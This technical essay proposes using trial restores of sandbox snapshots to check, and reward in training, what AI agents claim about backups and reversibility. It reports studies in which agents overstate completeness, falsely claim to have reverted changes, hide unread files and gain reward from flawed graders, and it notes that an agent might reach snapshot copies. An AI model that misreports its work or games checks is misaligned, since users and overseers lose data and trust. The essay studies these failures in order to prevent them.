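# Using trial restores to check and reward AI agents' claims about backups and reversibility

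## Why an agent's word about backups needs checking

An AI agent is a language model that uses tools to act. It runs commands, edits files and queries databases, often over many steps with nobody watching each one. As it works, it may tell its user that a backup exists, that a change can be undone, or that some data is lost for good. Each of these statements is a recoverability claim. People act on such claims when they approve a deletion because the agent wrote that a backup exists, or stop looking for a file because the agent wrote that it was gone.

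A trial restore is one way to check whether a recoverability claim is true. The tester copies the system, attempts the recovery in the copy, and compares the result with what was there before. Developers could use trial restores in training, giving agents a higher reward for claims that pass than for claims that fail.

### Rollouts, rewards and GRPO

The training here is reinforcement learning, roughly learning by trial and score. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes the basic loop, in which an agent's action takes an environment from one state to the next and the environment returns a reward for the new state. *ClawGym II* (2026) gives the details for agents with tools. A task consists of a user's instruction and an isolated environment, or sandbox, that keeps its state between steps. The agent works there over many turns, and when it stops, a scoring program evaluates the final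 workspace and issues one reward for the whole attempt, which is called a rollout. The sandbox, the task and the scoring program together form the training environment.

Some scoring programs apply fixed rules, such as running a set of tests, while others have a second language model grade the result against a list of criteria. Both kinds fit the cycle that *Belayer* (2026) describes, which is to generate a batch of rollouts, compute a reward for each, update the model, and repeat with the updated version. *Belayer* also stresses that an agent's commands change files and running programs, so a rollout consists of both the logged text and the state of the sandbox. Claims about backups need to be checked against the state of the sandbox.

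Group relative policy optimization (GRPO) is a widely used training algorithm. As *Audit Where Hacks Pay* (2026) explains, the model makes a group of attempts at each task, and GRPO scores each attempt against the group's average. If four attempts earn 1, 1, 1 and 0, the average is 0.75. GRPO makes the three successes, which are 0.25 above the average, more likely in future, and the failure, which is 0.75 below it, less likely. (Common versions also divide by the spread of the rewards, which affects the size of these changes but not their direction.) If all four attempts earn 1, the model learns nothing from them, because it learns only from differences within the group.

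Training rewards two behaviours equally if the scoring program gives them the same score. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to this kind of training, treats the scoring program as the reward function and warns that an agent will exploit any bug in it. An agent can do this without intending to, because training makes rewarded behaviour more common regardless of why it was rewarded.

### The shop's missing invoices

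Suppose a shop has 10,000 order rows in a database and 500 invoice files on disk. The owner asks an agent to clear out old orders. The agent dumps the database, which writes its contents to a file that can be used to rebuild them. Then it deletes the old orders and their invoices, and reports that everything is backed up and the deletion can be undone.

The dump is real and may be sound. But the invoices were never in the database, so nothing the agent saved will bring the deleted ones back. The agent need not have lied. It backed up the orders, then overstated this in its report as a backup of "everything". The owner may well find out months later, when a customer asks for an old invoice.

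When this scene runs inside a training environment, there are two saved copies of the shop's data, which are easy to confuse. The backup is the copy that the agent made or relies on, and its usefulness is in question. The snapshot is a copy of the sandbox that the environment makes and keeps out of the agent's reach. Environments already use snapshots for housekeeping. In *Terminal Agents Suffice for Enterprise Automation* (2026), for example, the platform returns to a fixed snapshot before each task so that one task cannot interfere with the next.

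In the shop, a snapshot from before the cleanup holds all 10,000 rows and all 500 invoices, so it can serve as a record of what a successful undo would have to bring back. The restore must not take the missing files from the snapshot, because then the invoices would reappear and the agent's false claim would pass. So would any other claim, including one about a backup that never existed.

### How often agents' reports are false

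The shop is invented, but reports like this one are common. *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (Yang, He and colleagues, November 2026) measures the problem most directly, by examining what coding agents tell developers about finished work. The researchers drew 500 sessions at random from SWE-chat, a collection of real conversations between developers and agents, and took one complete report from each session that had one. They excluded reports that were out of scope or that they could not classify, which left 435. One author compared the claims with the conversation and the tool records from before the report, and another verified the result. A claim counted as unfaithful if the records contradicted it or if it asserted more than they established. A missing test alone did not count against it.

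Of the 435 reports, 162 contained at least one unfaithful claim, which is 37.24%. Fifty-seven contained three or more.

The same researchers classified a separate set of 339 false claims by type. In each case, a user had challenged the claim and the agent had then admitted it was false or corrected it. Overstated success made up 69.3% of the claims. The largest subtype, with 110 claims, was overstated completeness, where the agent vouches for a whole collection but a required part is missing. The claim about "everything" in the shop example would belong to this subtype. Agents often made false statements alongside genuine work. In one case, an agent pushed a fix and reported that the live service was "deployed and healthy". The health check was real, but it was of the previous version, and the new one had not yet started.

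These sessions come from public repositories whose developers chose to share their logs, so the 37.24% may not hold elsewhere. The researchers also had only transcripts and could not rebuild the original machines. They left another 56 challenged claims uncoded because the records did not show the state of the work. In a training environment that keeps a snapshot, that state can be checked afterwards.

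In *What Breaks When LLMs Code?*, Al Hasan and Biswas (2026) filtered 16,586 GitHub issues about 13 coding models and tools and confirmed 547 safety failures by hand. Of the 547, 170 involved data loss and 86 (15.7%) involved what they label deception, meaning that the agent claimed an action or an investigation without evidence of having performed it. They apply the label to the agent's visible output and make no claim about intent.

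In one of their incidents, an agent made something very close to a false claim about reversibility. A developer told the agent, which was running Claude Sonnet 4.5, to add new code and leave all existing code alone. The agent changed a configuration file anyway, and the system would not start. When the developer objected, the agent repeatedly and falsely claimed to have reverted the change. It also reported a clean comparison with the old version while its modifications were still in place.

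Neither study counts backup claims separately, so the 37.24% figure does not estimate how often agents misstate their backups. The GitHub figures cannot provide that estimate either, because they cover only failures that people reported. The true rate for backup claims could be well above or well below either number.

Other work does at least make it unlikely that the problem is confined to one dataset. Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, gave twelve models feasible file-review jobs, with no broken tools and no pressure to mislead. In 67.9% of 1,140 runs the agent left at least one file entirely unread, and in 80.4% of those incomplete runs its report either claimed full coverage or kept quiet about the gap. Tang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users*, studied 20,574 real sessions and found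 inaccurate self-reporting in 22.58% of the 16,118 episodes where a developer pushed back. Its share grew over time even as the overall rate of such episodes fell. (Yang and colleagues took their challenged claims from this same category, so the two studies overlap.)

The danger should not be exaggerated. Tang and colleagues also found that only 11 of their episodes involved damage that was hard to reverse, and that about nine out of ten resulted in lost effort and trust. But a false claim about a backup does no harm until somebody needs the backup.

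### What ordinary rewards leave untested

Smyth and colleagues suggest, but did not test, that all this happens because harder tasks take more effort to finish, while claiming to have finished them still takes little. If the scoring program cannot distinguish finishing from claiming to have finished, training favours the claim. They point out that OpenAI blamed false claims by its o3 model on graders that rewarded attempts that looked successful, and that the company responded by rewarding honest admissions of failure.

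The most obvious mistake in checking an agent's claim is to score the wording of its report, and this happens even in tasks about data recovery. *ClawEnvKit* (2026), a system that generates environments for agents, includes a task in which the agent must recover a crashed SQLite database and report how many records it recovered. Keywords in the output, such as "recovery" and "integrity", determine 45% of the score, and another 5% depends on whether a file with the right name exists. An agent could therefore get half the score by using the right words and creating an empty file. The other half comes from a language model's judgement of the procedure and the reporting. No check compares the recovered rows with the rows that existed before the crash.

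The usual remedy is to ignore what the agent writes. *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026) explains that a summary can differ from what ran, so a reward computed from the summary can credit work that never happened. The environment in *Verifier-Grounded Agentic RL for Provably Correct Code* (2026) computes its score from its own record of verification results, so a model gains nothing by claiming that its program passes.

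That is a real improvement, but the claim doesn't lower the model's score either. If the scoring program ignores the report, nothing the model writes there affects its score, even though the shop owner has to rely on it.

A test of the finished task doesn't catch the false claim indirectly, either. *Finding Side-Effect Loopholes in AppWorld and WorkArena Verifiers* (2026) examined the checking programs of two agent benchmarks. The programs did their intended job well, rejecting 252 of 261 runs with planted missing or wrong work. But in six AppWorld cases, a run that did the job and also left an unwanted duplicate passed the same tests as the correct runs. Three published reward formulas depend only on the test verdicts, so they would give these runs the same reward as the correct ones. Similarly, in the shop, a test that checks whether the agent deleted the right orders and invoices passes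 whether or not a usable backup exists.

Suppose four rollouts attempt the cleanup. Three succeed and one deletes nothing. Two of the successful rollouts end with the false report, and the third ends with a warning that the dump leaves out the invoices. A reward for task success gives each success 1 and the failure 0. Each success scores 0.25 above the average, so GRPO reinforces each false report as strongly as the warning.

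Now suppose a judge reads only the final message and marks the honest report down to 0.6 because its warning makes the job sound unfinished. The average falls to 0.65. The false reports score 0.35 above that average and the honest one 0.05 below it, so training actively discourages the warning even though the honest rollout did the same work.

Final-state scoring can also miss the moment when recovery stops being possible. In *Failure as a Process*, Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026) annotated 1,184 failed runs on Terminal-Bench, a set of command-line tasks scored only on the final state. In half the runs, the agent had made its decisive error by step 7. In the median run, the agent passed the point after which it never recovered at around step 12, and the first visible sign of trouble came at around step 16. These were mostly ordinary task errors, and "never recovered" doesn't mean that recovery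 was impossible. The shop example has the same structure but is worse, because the invoices are beyond recovery as soon as the agent deletes them, and there may be no visible sign of this at any point in the rollout.

Yang and colleagues recommend scoring the agent's report separately from the task. For most claims, that means comparing the report with the records of the work. A claim that something can be recovered allows a stronger check, because it is a prediction that someone can test by attempting the recovery in a sandbox.

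### Published attempts so far

The nearest published work, *Can You Undo It?* (Waghmare and Sufi, November 2026), sorts the actions available to agents into five classes by how far someone can reverse them. Waghmare and Sufi tested some of these labels by carrying out recoveries on files, Git repositories and SQLite databases. At least one label held only under certain conditions. Their registry rated a Git commit as restorable, but the documented way of undoing it failed to bring back the state of a pending merge. The label did not show this limit, which is a fair argument for executing the recovery. However, they trained no agent, and they tested entries in a tool registry rather than an agent's statements. They also chose scenarios to probe particular entries, so the results give no general failure rate.

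Three related evaluations from the autumn of 2026 examine whether recovery succeeds, but none compares the outcome with what an agent had claimed about it or uses that comparison as a training reward. *Lost in Recovery* (2026) tests whether agents that operate a computer's interface can return it to an earlier state. The strongest open-source model managed this less than 1% of the time on average. *SecondChance* (2026) restores an environment to the moment just after an agent's mistake, verifies the restored state, and lets a model continue from there. *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (2026) replays recorded runs up to successive points and applies a known repair to find out whether the task could still be saved.

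Repeated searches of the preprint server arXiv in December 2026 found no training run that rewarded agents based on the result of an actual restore. The searches could have missed work described in other terms, and they did not cover companies' unpublished work. On the public record, the complete method is still a proposal. Researchers have tested its parts separately, mostly on other tasks, so any prediction of how agents would respond to the full method is an inference from those tests.

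## Turning a statement about recovery into a testable claim

The shop's agent reported that everything was backed up and the deletion could be undone. One tester might load the dump into an empty database, find all 10,000 order rows and pass the claim. Another might fail it because the invoices are missing. Both verdicts could be justified, because the agent didn't specify what must be restored.

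Research on automated planning has a precise definition of a reversible action, but it doesn't settle this either. According to the summary in *POLAR* (2026), a paper on blocking risky tool calls, an action is reversible if some sequence of further actions restores the initial state. One failed restore therefore doesn't refute a claim that an action is reversible, because a different sequence might still have worked. The definition also doesn't specify who would carry out the sequence, or by when. If a claim names its own procedure, a tester can run that procedure and look at the result.

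### The parts of a complete claim

Waghmare and Sufi want recovery declarations to be falsifiable. They think each one should identify the affected state, the saved information, the recovery action, the authority of whoever would perform it, and the conditions under which the action works. Spelling out those conditions gives a claim seven parts in total, and a mistake in any of them can make it false.

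The claim has to state its coverage, meaning the data or functions that will come back, which the shop's agent got wrong. It also has to name the earlier moment to which the restore returns. If the agent made its dump at 9:00 and began deleting at 10:00, a refund recorded on an old order at 9:30 is not in the dump. Agents do mix up versions in this way. In 12 of the 339 false claims that Yang and colleagues classified, the agent credited real work to the wrong state of a file or service. One agent pushed a fix and reported that it was in a pull request (a proposed set of code changes), but that pull request had merged more than an hour before the fix existed.

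A testable claim also needs a standard for how closely the restored data must match the original. The data might have to match byte for byte, or only row for row, or the shop might only need to be able to trade again. Waghmare and Sufi, for instance, sensibly compared the tables and rows of their SQLite databases and ignored the layout of the file on disk. The tester has to choose the standard before the restore, because the same result can pass under one standard and fail under another.

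The claim also needs a procedure, because "restore from the dump" could mean copying back the missing rows or replacing the whole database, and replacing it would erase any orders placed since the dump was made. It needs to specify who has the authority to run that procedure, because the owner may not have the administrator's password. It needs a duration, because a two-day restore may be useless to a shop that opens tomorrow. It also needs an expiry date, because a dump in a temporary folder will be gone by morning if the server empties that folder every night.

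### Four claims that sound alike

"It's backed up" can mean that a backup file exists, that the file is complete, that someone can restore it, or that the action itself is reversible. Evidence for one of these is often weak evidence for another.

PostgreSQL's manual page *pg_verifybackup* describes a tool that checks a backup of a whole database server without restoring it. The tool reads a file list that the server wrote at backup time, looks for missing and extra files, compares checksums (short fingerprints of each file's contents), and confirms that the log records needed for recovery are present and readable. The page still tells users to perform test restores and verify that the resulting databases work and appear to contain the correct data. It gives the example of a bug the tool cannot detect, in which the server writes log records with correct checksums but nonsensical instructions.

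Completeness also depends on the list of what the server was set to copy. This tool compares the backup with that list, so a backup of the shop's database could pass every check and still contain no invoices.

Reversibility is also a separate claim. If the agent had emailed each customer to say that the shop was closing their old orders, restoring the rows would not unsend the emails. An agent that renames a folder, however, can reverse the change without a backup. A training environment therefore has to test the claim the agent made, not whichever of the four is easiest to check.

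### The Reversibility Classes

Waghmare and Sufi's five classes provide a shared vocabulary for the last of these claims. They apply to an action that succeeds as requested, in a stated environment, for a stated "principal", the actor whose authority and recovery tools are being considered.

| Class | Name | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| R0 | No effect | The action changes nothing outside the agent, within a stated boundary |
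| R1 | Restorable | The principal can put the earlier state back exactly |
| R2 | Compensable | A known further action reaches an equivalent state that the principal accepts, at a bounded cost |
| R3 | Hard to recover | Recovery takes another person, an outside process or unbounded effort; changes to access, credentials, availability or physical state also belong here |
| R4 | Irreversible | Nothing can recall or make up for the effect, as with disclosure or unrecoverable destruction |

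Exact restoration has three requirements. First, a full record of the earlier state must exist, either in an accessible version history or in a copy made before the action. Second, the principal must already be able to write that state back without anyone else's help. Third, no outside party can have seen, received or acted on the changed state.

In the shop, the deleted orders are R1 if the owner can load the dump and no outsider has seen the change. The deleted invoices don't meet the requirement for a record, and no other copy exists, so they are R4. An action takes the highest class among its effects, so the whole cleanup is R4, although the agent described it as if it were R1.

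*Task-State Governance* (2026), which concerns agents that operate a screen, uses a simpler scheme that sorts actions into reversible, compensatable and irreversible. R3 adds a place for changes that somebody else might be able to undo. An owner without the administrator's password would want to know about such changes.

Waghmare and Sufi's registry assigns draft classes to 536 tools from 20 servers that use the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard way of connecting agents to software. It rates 333 tools as R0, 31 as R1, 18 as R2, 39 as R3 and 115 as R4. Each class reflects the tool's broadest effect, but rules can lower it for narrower uses. Unrecognised tools default to R4. MCP has its own hints about whether a tool is read-only or destructive, but these are too coarse to replace the classes. When Waghmare and Sufi translated the hints into classes, 118 of 481 comparable tools received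 a different class from the one in the registry, and none could be classed as R2 because the hints cannot express compensation.

To check the registry's labels, Sufi reviewed a sample of 150 tools and rated 148, leaving two unrated for lack of evidence. Of the 148 ratings, 75 matched the registry's, 67 were higher and six were lower. Waghmare and Sufi are right that this match rate of about half doesn't measure the registry's accuracy. An AI system proposed 139 of the ratings, which Sufi then approved in batches, and there was no second reviewer. AI also helped to draft the registry, so neither set of labels can be used as the standard for judging the other. At least one of the AI's suggestions was wrong, because it missed an option that lets a tool write to a file. The sample also wasn't representative, because it included every R1 and R2 tool but only 34 of the 333 rated R0.

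Only one of the 31 tools that the registry called restorable kept that label. Fifteen moved to R2, ten to R3 and five to R4, whereas 28 of the 34 R0 tools and 30 of the 34 R4 tools kept theirs. The differences included assumptions about whether outsiders had observed the change and who could perform the recovery. So the "restorable" label depended most on unstated assumptions, which is a good reason to attach the seven parts to it.

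### Reading claims from prose or asking for them in fields

An environment can have a language model read the agent's final report and list its claims. This tests the words the user will rely on, but the lists are unstable. In *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?*, Amatya, Setty and colleagues (2026) scored the same biographies and other factual answers twice and got identical lists of claims for fewer than half of them. If the same happens with backup reports, one report could earn two different rewards.

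Some prose is hard to classify. Advani (2026), in *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure*, used text patterns to sort the closing messages of 1,730 failed customer-service runs into false claims of success and honest admissions of failure, but about a fifth (361) matched both sets of patterns or neither. Yang and colleagues did better with a detector built on GPT-6 Astra and guided by their own classification of false claims, which caught 86.98% of the false claims in a set of real reports. The same model caught 59.71% when they simply asked it to find unfaithful claims. But no detector can extract a claim that the agent never wrote, so this method would miss the undisclosed gaps that Smyth and colleagues found.

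The alternative is to make the agent fill in fixed fields, which a program can read without interpretation and check for missing answers. Fixed fields don't ensure that the answers are true. Advani also studied AppWorld, where agents finish by writing "success" or "fail" to a database. Two of the four agent designs wrote "success" every time they finished, whatever had happened, and 3,120 runs ended with no status. In the two designs that sometimes reported failure, 1,425 of the 1,879 failed runs with a status were reported as successes.

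More elaborate fields may not help by themselves. Rocchia (2026), in *A Concurrent Structured Record Mirrored the Prose It Accompanied*, gave a model 100 synthetic logs in which a query had started but never returned its results. The model had to answer a question that depended on those results and append a structured record, with a section for anything unresolved. Every record had the right format, but in 71 of the 100 the model stated that nothing was unresolved (70 in a second run). In the second run, the records disclosed the missing results in the same 30 cases as the prose, so the fields added nothing about the gap for someone who had read the prose.

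This result comes from one untrained model reporting on logs of work it had not done, so it may not carry over to an agent that earns rewards for accurate fields. Encouragingly, when Rocchia asked whether any tool call had left data missing, the model's answer was yes for all 110 logs tested. A specific question seems to work better than an open space for reporting problems, though it also hints at the answer.

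*DynaRev* (2026), a benchmark for agents that browse the web, suggests a way to make the questions specific. Its evaluator generates claims from each requirement of the task together with the agent's final answer. If the user wants hotels with free breakfast, it writes a separate claim for every hotel that the agent returned. In the shop, an environment could likewise require one claim for each table or folder that the agent changed. This is what an accurate record would look like there:

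| Part | Orders | Invoices |
|---|---|---|
| Coverage | All 10,000 rows | All 500 files |
| Earlier moment | Just before the cleanup | Just before the cleanup |
| Exactness | Every value identical | Every file identical |
| Answer | Recoverable | Not recoverable from anything the agent saved |
| Procedure | Load the dump into a separate database and copy back the missing rows | None |
| Authority | The owner's database login | None applies |
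| Duration | Under ten minutes | None applies |
| Expiry | 30 days, when the server deletes old dumps | None applies |

Written in the same form, the original sentence would have "recoverable" in both columns, with the dump as the procedure for each. A tester could load the dump, find none of the deleted invoices, and mark the second column as failed without arguing about what "everything" meant.

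The prose still needs to be checked because the owner may read only the summary. An agent could fill in the table accurately and still write "everything is backed up" above it. The trial restore can test the claim in the fields, while a language model looks for contradictions between the fields and the report, which is easier than extracting every claim from the prose.

### Letting the task set the level of detail

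An agent that chooses its own claims can choose easy ones, such as "at least one order is recoverable." That claim would pass almost any trial restore but give the owner almost no useful information.

Ellinger and Groh (2026), in *Teaching Language Models to Adapt Answer Granularity to Their Confidence*, show how much more accurate a model can look when its answers are vague. They took the birth and death dates that a small model had given for famous people and reduced them to the century, which raised accuracy from 13.84% to 87.11%. To correct for this, they score a correct answer by how much it narrows a window of 1,000 years. A correct answer that is *w* years wide scores log(1000/*w*) ÷ log(365,000), which is 0.18 for a century, 0.54 for a year and 1 for a day. A wrong answer scores −1 and no answer scores 0. Under this rule, the century-level answers averaged only 0.034.

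Backups have no obvious equivalent of the width of a date, so the formula doesn't transfer directly, but its lesson about accuracy still applies. *Answer Only as Precisely as Justified* (Huang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) likewise reports both how much detail survives and how much of it is supported. In its test on long factual answers, withholding doubtful answers entirely raised the share of supported claims from 92% to 98%, but kept only 63% of the original detail.

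Rewarding a larger number of true claims creates a different loophole. *Learning to Reason for Factuality* (2025) uses a reward whose main term is *F*/(*T* + 1), where *T* is the number of claims in an answer and *F* is the number that evidence supports. Further terms reward detail and relevance. Amatya and colleagues found that this reward rises as an answer includes more claims that are true but beside the point. With the main term alone, a false claim about the invoices would score 0/2, or zero. If the agent added nine true claims about tables it had never touched, it would score 9/11, or 0.82, with the false claim still in place. (Irrelevant claims were about as common under other training methods that produced long answers, so the study shows that the reward permits padding, not that it taught the model to pad.)

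A fixed checklist is a better model for backups. *Knowledge-Level Consistency Reinforcement Learning* (2025) scores factual answers against one. One term measures how much of the checklist the answer recalls, and another measures how often the answer agrees with the items rather than contradicting them. An agent that mentioned only the shop's orders would be right about that item but miss half the list, and it would earn nothing for claims about untouched tables.

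The task should specify what must be restored, to what point in time and how exactly, who must be able to run the restore, how long it may take, and how long it must remain possible. The agent then says whether such a restore is possible and gives the procedure. The checklist can come from the environment's record of what the agent changed, and the instructions can ask about "every table and folder you changed" without naming the invoices. Naming them would spare the agent from having to notice that the invoices were never in the database, which is the skill the owner needs.

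Yang and colleagues propose a comparison that would expose a badly set level of detail. It scores three reports of the same work, one overstated, one faithful and one over-hedged. The task score should be the same for all three, but the reporting score should differ. In the shop, the over-hedged report might read "some data may be recoverable". If that scores as well as a report that lists the orders as safe and the invoices as gone, the task requires too little detail.

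## Saving and copying the sandbox

To test the claim that the shop's orders are recoverable, a training environment needs to save a record of the orders before the agent deletes anything and a snapshot of the whole sandbox at the moment the agent makes its claim. The record is the reference state, and the snapshot is the system on which the environment attempts the recovery.

Suppose the agent dumps the database at 9:00, starts deleting at 10:00 and reports at 10:20. A snapshot from 9:59 still contains every order and invoice, so restoring the dump there wouldn't show whether it can recover them. A snapshot from 10:20 contains the dump and the damaged database, which is what the owner would have to work with, but it no longer shows what the restore should bring back.

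If the agent keeps working after it reports, a test at the end of the rollout can give the wrong answer. The agent might delete the dump to free disk space, so a claim that was true at 10:20 would fail. Or it might make the backup only after reporting it, so a false claim would pass. When the claim comes in the final report, a snapshot at the end of the rollout is enough.

The reference state can be simpler, because nobody has to run it. An export of the rows and a copy of the invoice files would be enough. The difficulty is knowing when to save it, because an environment can't always tell in advance which command will destroy something. *Planarian* (Guo, Chen and colleagues, 2026), which presents a system for undoing agents' mistakes, tests the cautious option of taking a snapshot after every tool call. *DeltaBox* (Dong, Du and colleagues, 2026) describes an optional filter that skips the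 full snapshot when a step uses only commands on a read-only list and writes nothing to a file. Such steps accounted for 77% of the snapshots in a typical run.

### What the sandbox contains

Files are the obvious part. They include the dump, the remaining invoices, and also the restore program, its settings and any password it needs.

Running processes hold state that may not be on disk, such as open connections and unsaved data. An environment can sometimes ignore this state. *TenonAgent* (Zhang, Xuan and colleagues, 2026) shuts down idle sandboxes to free memory and later rebuilds them from saved files. It does this only if each action runs as a fresh process, all lasting changes are in designated folders, and no later step needs a background program, an open shell or a live connection. These conditions held at 93.4% of the points between actions on SWE-bench, a set of code-repair tasks,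 and at 100% on ScienceAgentBench, a set of data-analysis tasks. The shop probably wouldn't meet them, because its database server runs in the background. An environment could stop the server cleanly, copy the files and restart the server.

Databases combine both kinds of state. A server keeps recent changes in memory and spreads its data over many files, so copying a running database file by file can mix data from different moments. Restoring the files can also fail without an error. When Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026), in *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual*, restored saved database files in AppWorld, the program kept using a database it had cached in memory. They noticed only because they compared a fingerprint of the restored data with the original. Once they reset the cache, all 25 restored copies behaved identically.

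A test may start hours after the snapshot, so the environment should set the copy's clock to suit the claim being tested. For "this can be restored now", it should set the clock to the moment of the claim. If the clock jumps forward instead, a nightly job may empty the temporary folder and delete the dump before anyone tries it. For a claim about expiry, it should set the clock to a later date, because a test with the clock still at 10:20 can't show whether the dump will last 30 days.

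Random-number streams are the easiest part of the sandbox to forget. Programs that need random events usually generate them from a long sequence of numbers determined by a starting value, the seed. A program's position in that sequence is part of its state.

### Saving changes instead of everything

Taking a snapshot of a large sandbox would be slow if it meant copying every file. With copy-on-write, the snapshot and the live system share the same data, and a part is copied only when one of them changes it.

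One common kind of snapshot stores the filesystem in layers. The original files sit in a read-only layer, with an empty writable layer above it. When a program reads a file, the system looks in the top layer first, then in the ones below. If the program edits a file from a lower layer, the system copies the file to the top layer and changes the copy. If it deletes one, the system puts a marker in the top layer that hides the original. To take a snapshot, the system freezes the top layer and adds a new empty one above it. To restore the snapshot, it discards the layers added since then and starts again with an empty one.

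In the shop, the deleted invoices would still exist in a frozen layer, hidden by markers, so the trial restore must not be able to read that layer.

Memory has to be saved with a different tool, such as CRIU, which is widely used on Linux. CRIU stops a group of processes and writes their memory, open files and connections to disk as a checkpoint, from which it can rebuild the processes. Later checkpoints can be smaller because the operating system tracks which memory pages have changed. A faster method is the operating system's "fork" operation, which duplicates a process by copying the table that lists its memory pages. The parent and child then share each page until one of them writes to it. But the parent has to stay in memory, and the fork copies only one of its threads.

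A virtual-machine snapshot saves a whole simulated computer. The host pauses the machine, saves its memory and the state of its devices, takes a matching snapshot of its disk, and lets it run again. This captures the operating system and every process inside, so the environment's designers are less likely to leave out something the restore needs, but it also saves a lot that has nothing to do with the task. Firecracker, a popular virtual-machine program, doesn't include the disk in its memory snapshots, so the designers have to save it separately.

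### Why files and memory must match

If an environment saved the database server's memory at 10:20 and its files a minute later, the server would resume with memory that didn't match its files. If the trial restore then failed, the tester couldn't tell whether the fault was in the agent's dump or the environment's snapshot. Dong and colleagues describe two versions of this problem. A process that keeps running after a file rollback still has the old contents in memory, and a restored process may work on files that have changed since its memory was saved.

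Guo and colleagues prevent this by pausing the sandbox while they save it. Their system waits for running tool calls to finish and blocks new ones. It then freezes the sandbox's processes, saves their memory with CRIU, and takes a copy-on-write snapshot of the files. Next, it records its place in the log of calls to outside services and unfreezes the processes. It accepts the combined snapshot as valid only if every part succeeded.

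### DeltaBox and its alternatives

DeltaBox does the same job much faster than earlier systems by saving only what changed. Dong and colleagues measured agents repairing code and found that an average step changed 12.2% of process memory and about 0.005% of file data.

For files, DeltaBox uses the layers described above, but it can switch them while programs run. Standard Linux layers are fixed once the filesystem is in use, so changing them means closing every open file and often restarting the agent's program. When a program next uses a file it already had open, DeltaBox redirects the program to the right version. DeltaBox also copies only the 4-kilobyte blocks that an edit touches, not the whole file.

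To save memory state, DeltaBox waits until the agent's program has finished an action, then forks the program. The child stays frozen as a template while the original carries on. In the background, CRIU writes a second copy to disk. To restore, DeltaBox stops the current process, switches the file layers back and forks the template. The new process starts from the snapshot and receives no command until both files and memory are in place. If DeltaBox has discarded the template to save space, it rebuilds the process from the CRIU copy and loads memory pages as the process needs them.

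Dong and colleagues compared the systems by replaying recorded runs of a search agent on SWE-bench. The runs averaged about 26 snapshots and 28 restores each. They ran E2B and CubeSandbox, two sandboxes based on virtual machines, on their own hardware. The last row of the table shows a simpler method, which copies the files back and repeats the agent's earlier actions to rebuild the rest of the sandbox's state.

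| System | Mean time to save | Mean time to restore |
|---|---|---|
| DeltaBox, from a template | 10.83 ms | 1.86 ms |
| DeltaBox, from the CRIU copy | Written in the background | 9.29 ms |
| E2B | 1,072 ms | 424.7 ms |
| CubeSandbox | 839.8 ms | 643.9 ms |
| File copying with replay | 313.2 ms, once per run | 14.2 s |

The 10.83 ms doesn't delay the agent, because DeltaBox does the work while the agent waits for the language model's next response. The virtual-machine systems spend most of their restore time (61% for E2B and 54% for CubeSandbox) waiting for the agent's program to respond after the machine resumes. With file copying, the copying takes only 4% of the 14.2 seconds. Restarting the agent's program and reloading its indexes takes 45%, and repeating its earlier actions takes 51%.

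These figures don't apply directly to the shop. DeltaBox gets much of its speed by restoring processes inside a virtual machine that is already running, so its copies share an operating system. It doesn't save that system or any files outside the folder it manages, so the shop's database would have to be in that folder. The template also works only for a single-threaded program with no live child processes. Database servers usually run several processes, so the shop would need the slower route, and a large database would probably take longer than 9.29 ms.

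DeltaBox also has a security problem because it keeps its frozen layers and CRIU copies on the virtual machine's own disk, where an agent with administrator rights might be able to reach them. A training environment should store the reference state elsewhere. Snapshots that the host takes from outside the machine are safer in this respect, and their delay of about a second may be acceptable if the environment needs only two snapshots per rollout. DeltaBox's speed matters more if the environment saves after every command or needs many copies. It can start up to 64 copies from one saved state at 0.55 to 5.1 ms each, so a tester could check several claims from one report without one restore disturbing the next.

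### Checking a copy against the original

A snapshot can match the original in every recorded detail and still behave differently. Pakhomov and Nijkamp showed this on AgentCE-Bench, a benchmark in which tool calls can fail at random. They replaced the language model with a fixed script, so any difference had to come from the environment. They saved snapshots of 24 states, restored each five times, and confirmed that the copies had the same hash, a checksum of the whole saved state. Then they compared the copies with the live run as it continued from the same point.

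At a tool-call failure rate of 5%, the copies diverged from the live run in 9 of the 24 states. At a rate of 20%, they diverged in 20 states. But the five copies agreed with one another in all 24 states at both rates.

The environment decided whether a call failed by drawing the next number from a random stream, but the snapshot didn't record the environment's position in that stream. If the live run had already used 40 numbers, it would continue with the 41st, while every restored copy would start again from the first. Calls would then fail at the same points in every copy, but at different points in the live run. When Pakhomov and Nijkamp saved the position and restored it with the rest of the snapshot, every copy matched the live run at both failure rates.

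In a separate test, the hash check detected all 45 changes that the researchers had planted in saved states. But a hash covers only what the snapshot includes, and comparing copies does not reveal what the snapshot omits if the copies all start from the same wrong state.

As a control, the environment's designers should therefore run the same fixed commands in the original sandbox and in a copy restored from a snapshot, and compare the results step by step. If the original is no longer available, they can rebuild it by repeating all the recorded commands from the beginning with the same seed, which matched the live run in all 24 states. For backups, a sensible choice of commands would restore a backup that the designers made and know to be sound. Pakhomov and Nijkamp also recommend setting the required rate of agreement beforehand and reporting the measured rate.

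It is unclear how much this matters for trial restores, and nobody appears to have measured it for backups. The final grade didn't change in any of the 24 states, because the script could retry each failed step up to ten times. A restore procedure that gives up after one error could fail on a single unlucky draw and make an honest claim look false. The designers can turn off simulated tool failures during the test to avoid this.

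Virtual machines are harder to replay exactly because restoring one deliberately changes some of its random values. *Restoring Uniqueness in MicroVM Snapshots* (2021) explains that copying a machine also copies its secrets and values that are supposed to be unique. UAPI Group's *UAPI.14 VMGenID* therefore specifies an identifier that changes whenever someone restores or clones a machine. Linux responds by reseeding its central random-number generator, but Chalios (2022) pointed out that other generators and identifiers remained the same in every copy. A restored machine can thus produce a mixture of new and repeated "random" values. Most restores don't depend on these values, and the comparison with the original would expose one that does.

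### What snapshots leave out

Many snapshot systems skip some files on purpose. *AgentRewind* (Zhuang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) lets an agent return to an earlier point in its work and try again, which raised GPT-5.4's success rate on 82 engineering tasks from 62.2% to 87.8%. Its snapshots cover only the workspace folder. Within that folder, the system restores ordinary task files, deletes caches and build folders, and leaves excluded paths as they are, including password files and the Git history in the main folder. It doesn't restore empty folders or most file permissions.

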